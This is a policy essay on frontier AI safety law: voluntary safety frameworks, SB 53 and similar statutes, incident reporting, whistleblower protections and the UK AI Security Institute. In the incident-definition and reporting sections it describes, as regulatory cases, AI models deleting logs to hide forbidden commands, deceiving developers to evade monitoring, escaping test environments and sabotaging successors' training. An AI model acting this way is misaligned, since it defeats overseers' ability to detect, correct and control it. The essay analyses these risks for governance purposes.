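METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months.

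At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, promised governments that they would publish frameworks of this kind. They agreed to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They faced no penalty for breaking the promise. METR has since counted twelve developers with a published policy.

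California wrote the practice of publishing safety plans into law in September 2025 with SB 53, the successor to a broader bill, SB 1047, that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before. A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as "very light-touch".

### A promise its maker could withdraw

For more than two years, Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. It kept its existing protections, known as ASL-3, which are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. But stronger measures for more dangerous models, including security against hackers working for a state, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also began publishing a risk report every three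 to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it describes as public but not binding.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved slowly. Some safeguards were also more than one company could achieve alone. The research institute RAND had found that the highest level of security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was "currently not possible".

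Competition was the main reason. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made the same point to TIME.

The pledge had never been as firm as it looked, as Williams and Freund show in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. They point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They think the change in version 3.0 makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but on balance they prefer it to a promise the company would not have kept. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher and describes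 Anthropic as "basically giving up on hard commitments".

Williams and Freund fairly defend Anthropic's candour, but their argument also shows how little the public could rely on the pledge. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which nobody could enforce either.

Even if Anthropic had made the pledge in a framework governed by SB 53, it could have removed the pledge by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic explained the change the same day. The statute does prohibit a company from leaving such a pledge on its website and releasing a model in breach of it.

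The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so a signatory that skips its safety audit breaks no law. State law might help indirectly. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so California could seek a penalty against a signatory for announcing an audit that never took place.

### What the four verbs make enforceable

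*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act use the same verbs.

| Verb | What the developer must do | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Put its procedures in a document | The plan leaves out a required topic |
| Implement | Provide the staff, tools and authority to carry it out | The plan relies on a testing team that the company never hired |
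| Comply with | Follow it in each case | The company releases a model before running a test the plan requires |
| Publish | Put it where the public can easily find it | Staff follow a plan that outsiders have never seen |

The words "comply with" add the most, because they make a developer's own promises legally binding. A developer that promises a test before every release can face a penalty for skipping one, even though the test appears in no statute.

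California's penalty clause covers a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document or fails to comply with its own framework, with a maximum of $1 million per violation. It does not separately list failure to implement the framework, so a company that never implements its plan is easiest to penalise once it departs from the plan in a particular case. New York's clause has the same gap. The U.S. House of Representatives text penalises any violation of the section that contains the framework duty, and counts each day as a separate violation.

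A developer may redact from what it publishes only what it needs to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow. California also requires it to keep the unredacted text for five years.

A company can also decide which of its promises to put in the statutory plan. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with legal requirements in separate documents. It released its plan for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that no other major AI company had yet detailed one. California's attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy is also a framework under SB 53, which defines the term broadly as documented protocols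 to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. Anthropic could reasonably reply that it has publicly said which document is its statutory plan. A legislature could close this gap by making every published safety promise binding, but companies would then publish fewer.

Anthropic's two documents show one benefit of a statute. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of the voluntary policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers both, along with cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The company would find it hard to drop nuclear weapons from the framework because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes them.

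### What a plan must contain

California, New York and Illinois require a plan to cover the same ten topics:

1. how the developer uses national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
2. the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and how it assesses models against them;
3. the safeguards it applies as a result;
4. how it reviews the results and the safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
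5. its use of outside assessors;
6. when it will update the plan, and when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. how it protects the weights of unreleased models;
8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. the internal governance that ensures staff carry out the plan;
10. risks from its own use of its models, including a model getting around human oversight.

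California and the Illinois General Assembly ask how the developer "approaches" these topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York therefore has firmer grounds for rejecting a vague plan, though its statute doesn't define how much detail is enough.

The FRONTIER Act lists nine topics but omits the third of the state topics. Its July text requires a developer to describe how it reviews "such mitigation" before deploying a model, but no earlier item requires it to describe the safeguards it applies. The omission looks like a drafting slip. The bill's definition of a framework mentions mitigation, and a regulation could fill the gap, but the sponsors could fix it more easily in the rewrite.

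The EU Code of Practice calls for more detail on how a company decides that a risk is acceptable. METR (2025) drew up a model framework based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter. It has sections on identifying and analysing risks, deciding whether they are acceptable, and judging how well the safeguards work. Another section is for estimating when the company's models will reach higher risk tiers. None of the US texts calls for that estimate, which would give a regulator some warning of when it will need new tests.

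### Why a vague plan is the easiest to obey

None of these laws specifies what a developer's thresholds should be. Suppose one company promises that its safeguards will stop 99% of attempts to misuse a model. If they stop 97%, it has broken its plan. If a rival promises "appropriate safeguards" and they stop 80%, nobody can show that it has broken its plan, although its model is far easier to misuse. A penalty for breaking the plan therefore gives both companies a reason to make weaker and less precise promises.

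Published frameworks were weak before any penalty applied. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices already in use among the twelve would have scored 52%. The scores apply only to the documents, so a company with a poor plan might still take good precautions.

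In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promises "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which are AI systems that screen prompts and answers for dangerous material. This clause is better than many because it gives a baseline. A more precise promise would also specify how to measure robustness, who should measure it, and what happens if the safeguards get worse.

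Suppose a test found that 1% of expert attacks got past the original classifiers. The clause could then read as follows, with invented numbers:

> Every three months, an outside tester will make 2,000 attempts to get prohibited weapons help from each deployed model, using attacks the company has not seen. The safeguards fail if more than 20 attempts succeed. The company will publish the number of successes within 14 days of the test. Within 48 hours of a failure, the company will restrict advanced biology and chemistry questions to approved users until the safeguards pass a new test.

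An outsider could find a breach of this clause without seeing any confidential material. The company has broken its promise if it publishes no result by the fifteenth day, or if the safeguards fail and an ordinary account can still get answers to advanced biology questions three days later. The attacks stay secret. The outsider has to trust the tester, which is one reason to audit the test records.

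The new clause is slightly stricter than the old one. A safeguard that lets through exactly 1% of attacks would, by chance, fail about 44% of these tests. To pass 95% of them, the company would need to reduce the true rate to about 0.7%. It would also take on a legal risk that its rivals avoid by staying vague, so it has little reason to adopt the clause unless they must adopt it too.

### Three remedies compared

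A regulator can set the minimum contents of a published safety plan. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue such rules and would require a review of them every year. New York may be able to do something similar. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that the state's law gives rulemaking power to a new state office. SB 53 gives no agency the power to add to its ten topics, but California can still decide how strictly to read them. Ziosi lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state faces in implementing the law.

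A good rule would require a named test, a score, a safeguard, a deadline and a responsible officer for every threshold. Every developer would then have to be this specific, so a vague plan would no longer be the safest choice for a developer. But a company could still pick an easy score.

With an outside standard of adequacy, an assessor can reject a plan that is precise but weak, such as one that sets scores that are easy to meet. The FRONTIER Act would apply a standard like this to very large developers. The standard works best when plans must also have certain minimum contents, because if a plan is vague, the assessor has to guess what the company will do.

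The third remedy requires developers to publicly justify material changes to their plans within 30 days. It is the least burdensome remedy, and all four US texts already include it. The rule discourages a company from quietly weakening its plan, but no official has to accept the reasons. The states also leave "material" undefined, so the developer first decides whether the rule applies, whereas the FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary set criteria.

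The 30 days also run after the change, so a developer in California could adopt a weaker plan, release a model under it the next day, and publish the plan and its reasons for the change four weeks later. Anthropic revised its voluntary policy four times between February and July 2026, at intervals of 27 to 43 days. It publishes a marked-up copy of each revision. But if a less open company revised its statutory plan that often and took the full 30 days each time, the public would usually be reading an old version.

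A better rule would let a company strengthen its plan immediately but require it to publish any weakening 30 days before it takes effect. A weaker threshold should also not apply to a model whose test results the company has already seen.

Minimum contents should come first of the three, because the other two depend on a plan specific enough to judge. Common rules would also partly address Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge. SB 53 holds each company to its own plan, so a company with a strict plan still bears burdens that a rival with a lax one avoids. Anthropic concluded that its recommendations would work best if third parties oversaw all the relevant developers. It has since proposed that governments should be able to block dangerous models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

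### Whether early rules would freeze poor practice

The main objection to detailed requirements is that nobody yet knows what a good plan looks like, so early rules could lock in bad plans. Williams and Freund do not expect today's frameworks to stay adequate, and they welcome Anthropic's willingness to keep revising its own.

Anthropic's revisions to its policy are good evidence for this view. The previous policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Version 3.0 replaced it with a threshold for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It also added a category for sabotage, in which a model with access to sensitive systems manipulates how its successors are trained or deployed. A law that had copied the 2024 version would have omitted sabotage.

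The objection is strong against writing particular thresholds or tests into a statute, but much weaker against requiring a company to name a test, publish the result and state in advance what it will do if the model fails. The company could still replace the test when a better one appeared. The regulator could also let developers depart from a required item if they publish their reasons and show that their alternative protects the public at least as well.

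Waiting also has a drawback. Twelve companies wrote frameworks under almost no legal pressure, and the best framework earned about a third of the available marks. A minimum based on the best practices already in use across those companies would require nothing untried, yet it would be well above any single company's framework.

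## Progress reports and incident reports

Even a precise safety plan is of little use to outsiders if they never learn what the company did. Legislatures therefore require developers to report, and a law that sets targets would need four kinds of report.

- In a transparency report, a developer describes a model and its risks to the public when it releases the model.
- In an internal-use summary, it describes to a government agency the catastrophic risks from models its own staff are using, including models it may never release.
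- In an incident report, it warns the authorities that something has gone wrong, so that they can respond and prevent a repeat.
- In a progress report, it would show how far it is from a target, early enough for someone to act on a shortfall.

California, New York and Illinois require all of these except the progress report.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a smaller frontier developer's transparency report may contain nothing about safety. Every frontier developer must list its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Only large frontier developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for what they disclose.

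### Deadlines and recipients

| Report | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report, all three states | On or before release of a new or substantially changed model | Anyone, on the developer's website | The report, with redactions |
| Internal-use summary, California | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
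| Internal-use summary, New York and Illinois | Every three months by default | New York: Department of Financial Services. Illinois: emergency management agency | Nothing |
| Incident report, California | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
| Incident report, New York | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Yearly anonymised summary, from 2028 |
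| Incident report, Illinois | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Yearly anonymised summary, from 2029 |
| Urgent notice, all three states | 24 hours, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | Nothing |
| Serious incident report, EU Code | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office | No routine publication |
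| Progress report against a target | None | None | Nothing |

The starting point of a deadline matters as much as its length. Suppose a model injures someone on 1 March, engineers suspect the model on 4 March, and the company's lawyers agree on 10 April. In Illinois, the deadline runs from when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so the report is due by 7 March. In California, it runs from "discovering" the incident, and the company could argue that it has until 25 April. In New York, it runs from either a determination or a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The law doesn't state that the earlier one governs, though that is the natural reading.

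Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* lists incident reports among the duties that begin in 2028, but the Illinois bill applies that date only to the framework and the audit. Developers should assume they must report incidents from 1 January 2027.

A report filed within three days usually contains little detail, because nobody knows much by then. The states ask for the date, a short description and the reasons why the event qualifies. A developer that learns more "may" file an amended report, but doesn't have to. The EU Code is better here because it calls for an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

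### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three states use the same four-part definition, and in most cases somebody has to get hurt before a developer must report anything.

Accessing, altering or stealing a frontier model's weights without authorisation counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights, the developer would have no duty to report it to the state under this part of the definition. That duty would begin only after someone used the copy to injure a person and the developer found out, by which time the authorities could do little about the theft. The EU Code treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach whether or not anyone is hurt.

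SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines the same term more broadly, to include theft of weights that causes damage to property. That definition only helps determine which employees are protected and doesn't change what the company must report.

Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. On the natural reading, the incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that cost hospitals $900 million would fall below the damage threshold. A developer could also read the clause to cover smaller harm from a danger that might have become catastrophic, but it has no reason to choose a reading that requires it to report more. On the natural reading, the clause adds little, because the authorities would probably learn of such a large incident from other sources.

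Developers must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, though none of the statutes defines loss of control. If a frontier model running a laboratory robot escapes its operators' control and breaks a technician's arm, the developer must report it. The clause doesn't cover a model that escapes onto the internet and breaks into another company's files without injuring anyone. California said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

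Deception of the developer is the only part of the definition that can apply when no harm has occurred. It applies only when a model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. If a model doing ordinary programming work deletes log entries to hide a forbidden command, that looks like a reportable incident, but the developer is the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased. The clause does not cover a model that deceives a customer or another company's security staff.

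The clause also excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Some exemption is necessary because testers deliberately try to make models deceive them and would otherwise have to report every time they succeeded. The exemption covers only evaluations designed for that purpose, so unexpected deception during a test of hacking skill could still have to be reported. But the developer describes each test and can define its purpose broadly. The exemption should end as soon as a model affects anything outside the test environment, whatever the test's purpose.

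In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to widen the law. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require models to be monitored during training or evaluation for behaviour that "could bypass" another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) calls OpenAI the first major AI laboratory to seek changes to the law. Nathan Calvin, who has tracked how OpenAI engaged with the bill, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

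The proposal would cover models that break into other companies, and the word "could" would extend it to near misses. However, as quoted, it requires monitoring but not reporting the results, and it doesn't cover the theft of weights by an outsider.

California has no routine process for fixing the definition. The state reviews parts of SB 53 every year, but the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists only three terms for review, all about which models and companies the law covers. The legislature may get another chance to fix the definition in 2027. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state published recommendations for further AI safety legislation, including on emergency response.

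A better definition would drop the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control. There is a precedent in aviation, where US aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an in-flight fire or a failure of the flight controls, even if no one is hurt.

### A model that comes and goes between two reports

Reports due on fixed dates can arrive too late when a company moves quickly. Suppose a developer sends California its internal-use summary on 31 March. It finishes training a new model on 10 April, and from 15 April hundreds of its engineers use the model to write code and run experiments. It releases the model on 20 June with a transparency report. The next internal-use summary is due on 30 June, ten days after the release.

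The state would then learn of 66 days of heavy internal use ten days after they ended. If the model had been quietly weakening the company's security controls in May, officials could no longer prevent it. The example is plausible, since Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026.

The delay could be even longer. California lets the developer set any reasonable alternative schedule, whereas New York's office has to agree to one. The duty also covers only a summary of "any assessment" the developer has made, so a company that assessed nothing in the spring could argue that it had nothing to summarise, though it might then be breaching its own safety framework.

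Event-based reports solve the timing problem. The law could require notice within a few days after a developer starts using a model extensively in-house or a model crosses a capability threshold. In the example, the state would hear about the model in April.

An event-based duty depends on the developer recognising the event and admitting to it. If an agency receives nothing for six months, it can't tell whether nothing happened or the company decided that nothing qualified. A scheduled report requires a named person to state in writing that nothing happened, and SB 53 already prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A law needs both kinds of report, so that developers report events as they occur and also account each quarter for any periods when they reported none.

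### What a progress report would contain

No state requires progress reports because none has set a target to measure progress against. The nearest equivalents are voluntary, such as Anthropic's risk reports and safety goals.

Suppose a law says that once a model breaks into the regulator's test network in 10% of attempts, its developer must have a safeguard that lets through no more than 1% of misuse attempts. The core of a useful quarterly report would fit in a few lines. The numbers are invented.

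| Measure | Limit | Last quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts in which the model breaks into the test network | Safeguard required from 10% | 3% | 6% |
| Misuse attempts that get past the safeguard | No more than 1% | 9% | 5% |

If each rate keeps changing by the same factor every quarter, the model will reach 10% in about ten weeks, while the safeguard will take about eight months to reach 1%. The developer would have to hold the model back for roughly six months or assign more people to the safeguard now. A transparency report would contain these results only when the company wanted to release the model, and an incident report would come after the safeguard had failed.

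The report should also give the number of attempts, the exact versions tested, and any unreleased models the developer left out. It should give a reason and a new date for every missed milestone. If the developer changes a test, it should report results from the old and new versions side by side for at least one quarter. Otherwise, it could hide a bad trend by switching tests.

Developers will object that such a report reveals when their next model is coming. That is a fair reason to send the full version only to the regulator and publish it after release, but the regulator should still get the figures.

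### Redaction and whistleblowers

Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but the two need different rules. A trade secret can stay valuable for years, but a developer shouldn't be able to cite trade secrecy to conceal whether a model crossed a danger threshold, since that result alone doesn't show a rival how to build the model. Security details are often dangerous only temporarily. If testers find a prompt that defeats a safeguard, the developer should withhold the prompt until it has fixed the weakness, but it can still disclose that the safeguard failed.

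SB 53's redaction clause applies only to documents that a developer publishes, so it doesn't let developers redact incident reports or internal-use summaries sent to the state. But the developer decides what goes into a summary, and the act doesn't expressly let the Office of Emergency Services demand the full assessment behind it. All three states exempt both the reports and the summaries from public-records requests.

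Employees can report some of what a company leaves out. California and Illinois protect certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if it does not meet the definition of a critical safety incident. An employee could therefore tell the attorney general about stolen weights that the company had no duty to report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing.

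California's SB 53 requires an anonymous channel, as Illinois does, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the channel as an Illinois improvement on California's law. California's protection is stronger in one respect. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The whistleblower section of the Illinois General Assembly text has no such rule. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

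The special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They exclude contractors and probably most of the engineers who train the models, who may be the first to see a problem. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation, but it is little help to someone who has seen a danger that breaks no law. Both states should extend the special protections to anyone who works on frontier models, including contractors.

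### Getting someone to read the reports

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* helped shape SB 53. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the report warned that adverse events are hard to define clearly and that governments may lack the resources to monitor incident reports.

The present definition is so narrow that agencies may receive almost no reports, but a wider one could bring in more than they can handle. Suppose ten developers each reported five near misses a week, or 2,600 a year in total. If each report took an analyst a full day, the agency would need about twelve full-time analysts with skills that AI companies pay very well for.

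In California, developers and the public can submit reports through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports but may ignore those from the public. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering those states' laws, while California's SB 53 includes no such charge. Ziosi treats how to sort incident information as one of the main choices California still has to make.

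When a company doesn't share a warning with the rest of its industry, others can repeat its mistake. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early on the way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned only its own pilots. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots report near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for urgent hazards and sends out warnings. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days, except for accidents and crimes.

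None of the AI laws requires the agency that receives an incident report to warn other developers, though the states may pass reports to other parts of government. Such a warning would have saved the TWA flight. If one company's model escapes from a widely used test environment, its rivals may be running the same software at the time. The agency should have to send them an anonymised technical warning within days.

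Aviation's promise of leniency for those who report mistakes is harder to copy. It works for individual pilots, who gain little from a mistake that could kill them, but a company may profit from the shortcut that caused an incident. There are also so few frontier developers that rivals could often guess which one had filed a report. An AI law could protect employees who report incidents and reduce the penalty for companies that disclose them promptly, without giving those companies immunity.

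To keep the workload manageable, the law could require full reports only for stolen weights, escapes from a test environment, harm to outsiders and deception that defeats monitoring. Developers could log lesser events on a standard form and submit the logs every quarter. Illinois already requires machine-readable risk summaries in transparency reports. Making the logs machine-readable too would let a small agency search thousands of entries for a pattern and ask for details only where it found one.

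## The advisory body and the review of the law

An agency can learn from incident reports and logs what has gone wrong at each developer. Someone then has to judge whether the law is still strong enough, and tell the government even when it would rather not hear the answer. The Climate Change Committee does this for British climate policy. No frontier AI law has set up an equivalent, though several governments have expert bodies that do part of this work.

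### Four powers and five bodies

An adviser is hard to ignore if it has four things:

1. access to confidential evidence, such as test results for models that a company has not released;
2. freedom to publish without a minister's permission;
3. a duty on the government to reply by a deadline, with reasons for any advice it rejects;
4. funding and appointments that a minister cannot change after an unwelcome report.

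An adviser that sees only public documents can do little more than repeat the companies' own claims. If it sees everything but cannot publish its advice, its influence depends on whether a minister listens.

| Body | Confidential evidence | Freedom to publish | Duty on government to reply | Protected funding and appointments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | If companies agree | Evidence, but not usually policy advice | None | None |
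| EU scientific panel | Through the Commission | No guarantee in the AI Act | No deadline in the AI Act | In part |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | If companies agree | At its department's discretion | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act expert panels (proposed) | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | None | Left to regulations |
| California group under Executive Order N-9-26 | No power to compel it | No right in statute | None in statute | None in statute |

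The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has the strongest technical reputation of the five but almost no legal protection. It depends on companies for access to their models. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs found in 2024 that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release. In 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

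The institute is part of the science department, DSIT. It publishes a regular report on what the best models can do, but DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* explains that the report is not meant to recommend policy. In February 2025 the minister in charge changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" and ruled out work on bias and free speech. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* shows that he made these changes by announcement, which required no vote in Parliament.

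The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* identifies Jade Leung as both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser in December 2025. The two posts gave her direct access to the prime minister but would have made it awkward for her to criticise his policy in public.

The EU panel has the best legal position. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, it can send the Commission a formal alert when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model or ask the developer to restrict it, but the Act does not require the Commission to do any of these. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer. The Commission chooses the panel's members, who must be independent of AI developers, but it could not abolish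 the panel without new legislation.

The American centre tests models under voluntary agreements. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* puts the centre's budget at about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's, and refers to it by a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, the panels' role would be limited to advising the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security on granting and revoking the licences of IVOs. It would not include advising that the rules themselves are too weak.

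California's group rests on an executive order, which can direct state agencies but cannot by itself make private companies hand over their records. A later governor can revoke the order, and Gavin Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the group's future depends on his successor.

### The letter of November 2026

The British institute usually says little about policy, which makes its letter to Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, more striking. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (29 November 2026) that they remained "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes their view that current safety techniques have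 "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

Inc. Russia summarises the reasoning. AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones. If the models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, the companies will have to rely on other AI systems to check the work, and any mistakes those systems miss may carry over into the next generation of models. This could happen even if people still direct much of the research. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, so governments learn about them late. Developers set their own limits on acceptable risk, and outsiders often cannot check whether developers keep to those limits.

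The directors acknowledged that shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, and that many of the figures supporting their case were the developers' own estimates. They also warned that signs of AI improving itself without human involvement may appear only after the process has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

Burnham had the institute publish the letter within a day, on 30 November, and quoted it that afternoon to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered developers the institute's help with independent testing. He promised to pass a cybersecurity bill but proposed no law on frontier developers. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said at the Labour Party conference earlier that autumn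 that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

Burnham's main proposal is international. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
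- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The guardrail on independent checks addresses the institute's complaint that outsiders often cannot verify developers' claims. It does not specify who would choose the experts, what they could see or what would happen if they found a problem. The institute is due to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami, but Inc. Russia describes them as voluntary.

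The leaders will meet in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will be eight times as long by then. Burnham said that waiting for the summit would be too late. Even if the leaders agree, each country would need its own law to bind companies. President Trump has dismissed the need for guardrails.

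A statutory duty to reply would have made Burnham answer the findings one by one, though no faster. For example, in reply to the finding that outsiders often cannot check developers' risk limits, the government would have had to say whether it would compel access and by what date, or why it would not. With a 30-day deadline, Parliament would have had the answer by 29 December. The Climate Change Act gives ministers about three and a half months, from 30 June to 15 October. AI time horizons would nearly double in that period.

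The duty to reply would matter more for a letter that the prime minister did not want. Burnham chose to publish this one, which supported his plans for the G20, but a successor could leave the next one unpublished. MPs can question the government, as they did after the Hugging Face breach, when they wrote to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. But they can't ask about a warning unless they know it exists. Even with a duty to reply, a government could still decline to act, as British ministers have done when they rejected climate advice.

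### Whether the institute should become a regulator

ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, proposes making the institute an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) makes a similar case, arguing that the institute already has the technical expertise.

Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that voluntary access is a poor basis for overseeing dangerous models. The institute can warn a developer about a risk but cannot make it act. Companies may also become less willing to share models as the models get more dangerous, because a company that carries on after a warning is easier to sue for negligence. The reports of withheld models suggest this is a real problem, though the companies may have had other reasons.

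The opposing fear is that companies would share less with an institute that could punish them. Sharing less would hurt the companies too, because the institute's testers find weaknesses that developers can then fix. DSIT reports that the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The November letter drew on data that OpenAI and Anthropic had shared. Taylor (2026) notes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute also keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese work on AI agents.

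When a member of the House of Lords asked about binding functions in October 2025, the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). This leaves the question open for frontier models, because a bank regulator can control how a bank uses a model but cannot inspect the laboratory that trained it. The Tony Blair Institute also points out that many regulators lack technical expertise in AI.

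Ritchie takes the fear of losing trust seriously and proposes two separate bodies with strict limits on what they tell each other. The institute already keeps companies' secrets from the competition and communications regulators. Separation is the better design, but it needs an exception for imminent danger. For example, if the institute finds in a confidential test that a model can disable its developer's monitoring, and the developer plans to release the model within days, the institute should have to tell the regulator. Companies should know about this exception in advance.

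The regulator could also enforce the institute's right to test models. A law can compel a company to hand over a model and its test results, but the institute will always rely on trust to hear about engineers' vague worries. That is a good reason not to let it issue fines. However, the two bodies would compete for the same small pool of specialists.

### From a warning to a binding change

A government that accepts its adviser's warning needs a legal way to act on it. Passing a new act is slow, as Britain's wait for its promised law shows, but a statute can provide four other ways.

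- Delegated rulemaking lets an agency write binding rules within limits that the legislature has set.
- An annual review makes the agency reconsider those rules on a fixed schedule.
- A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, which forces a fresh vote.
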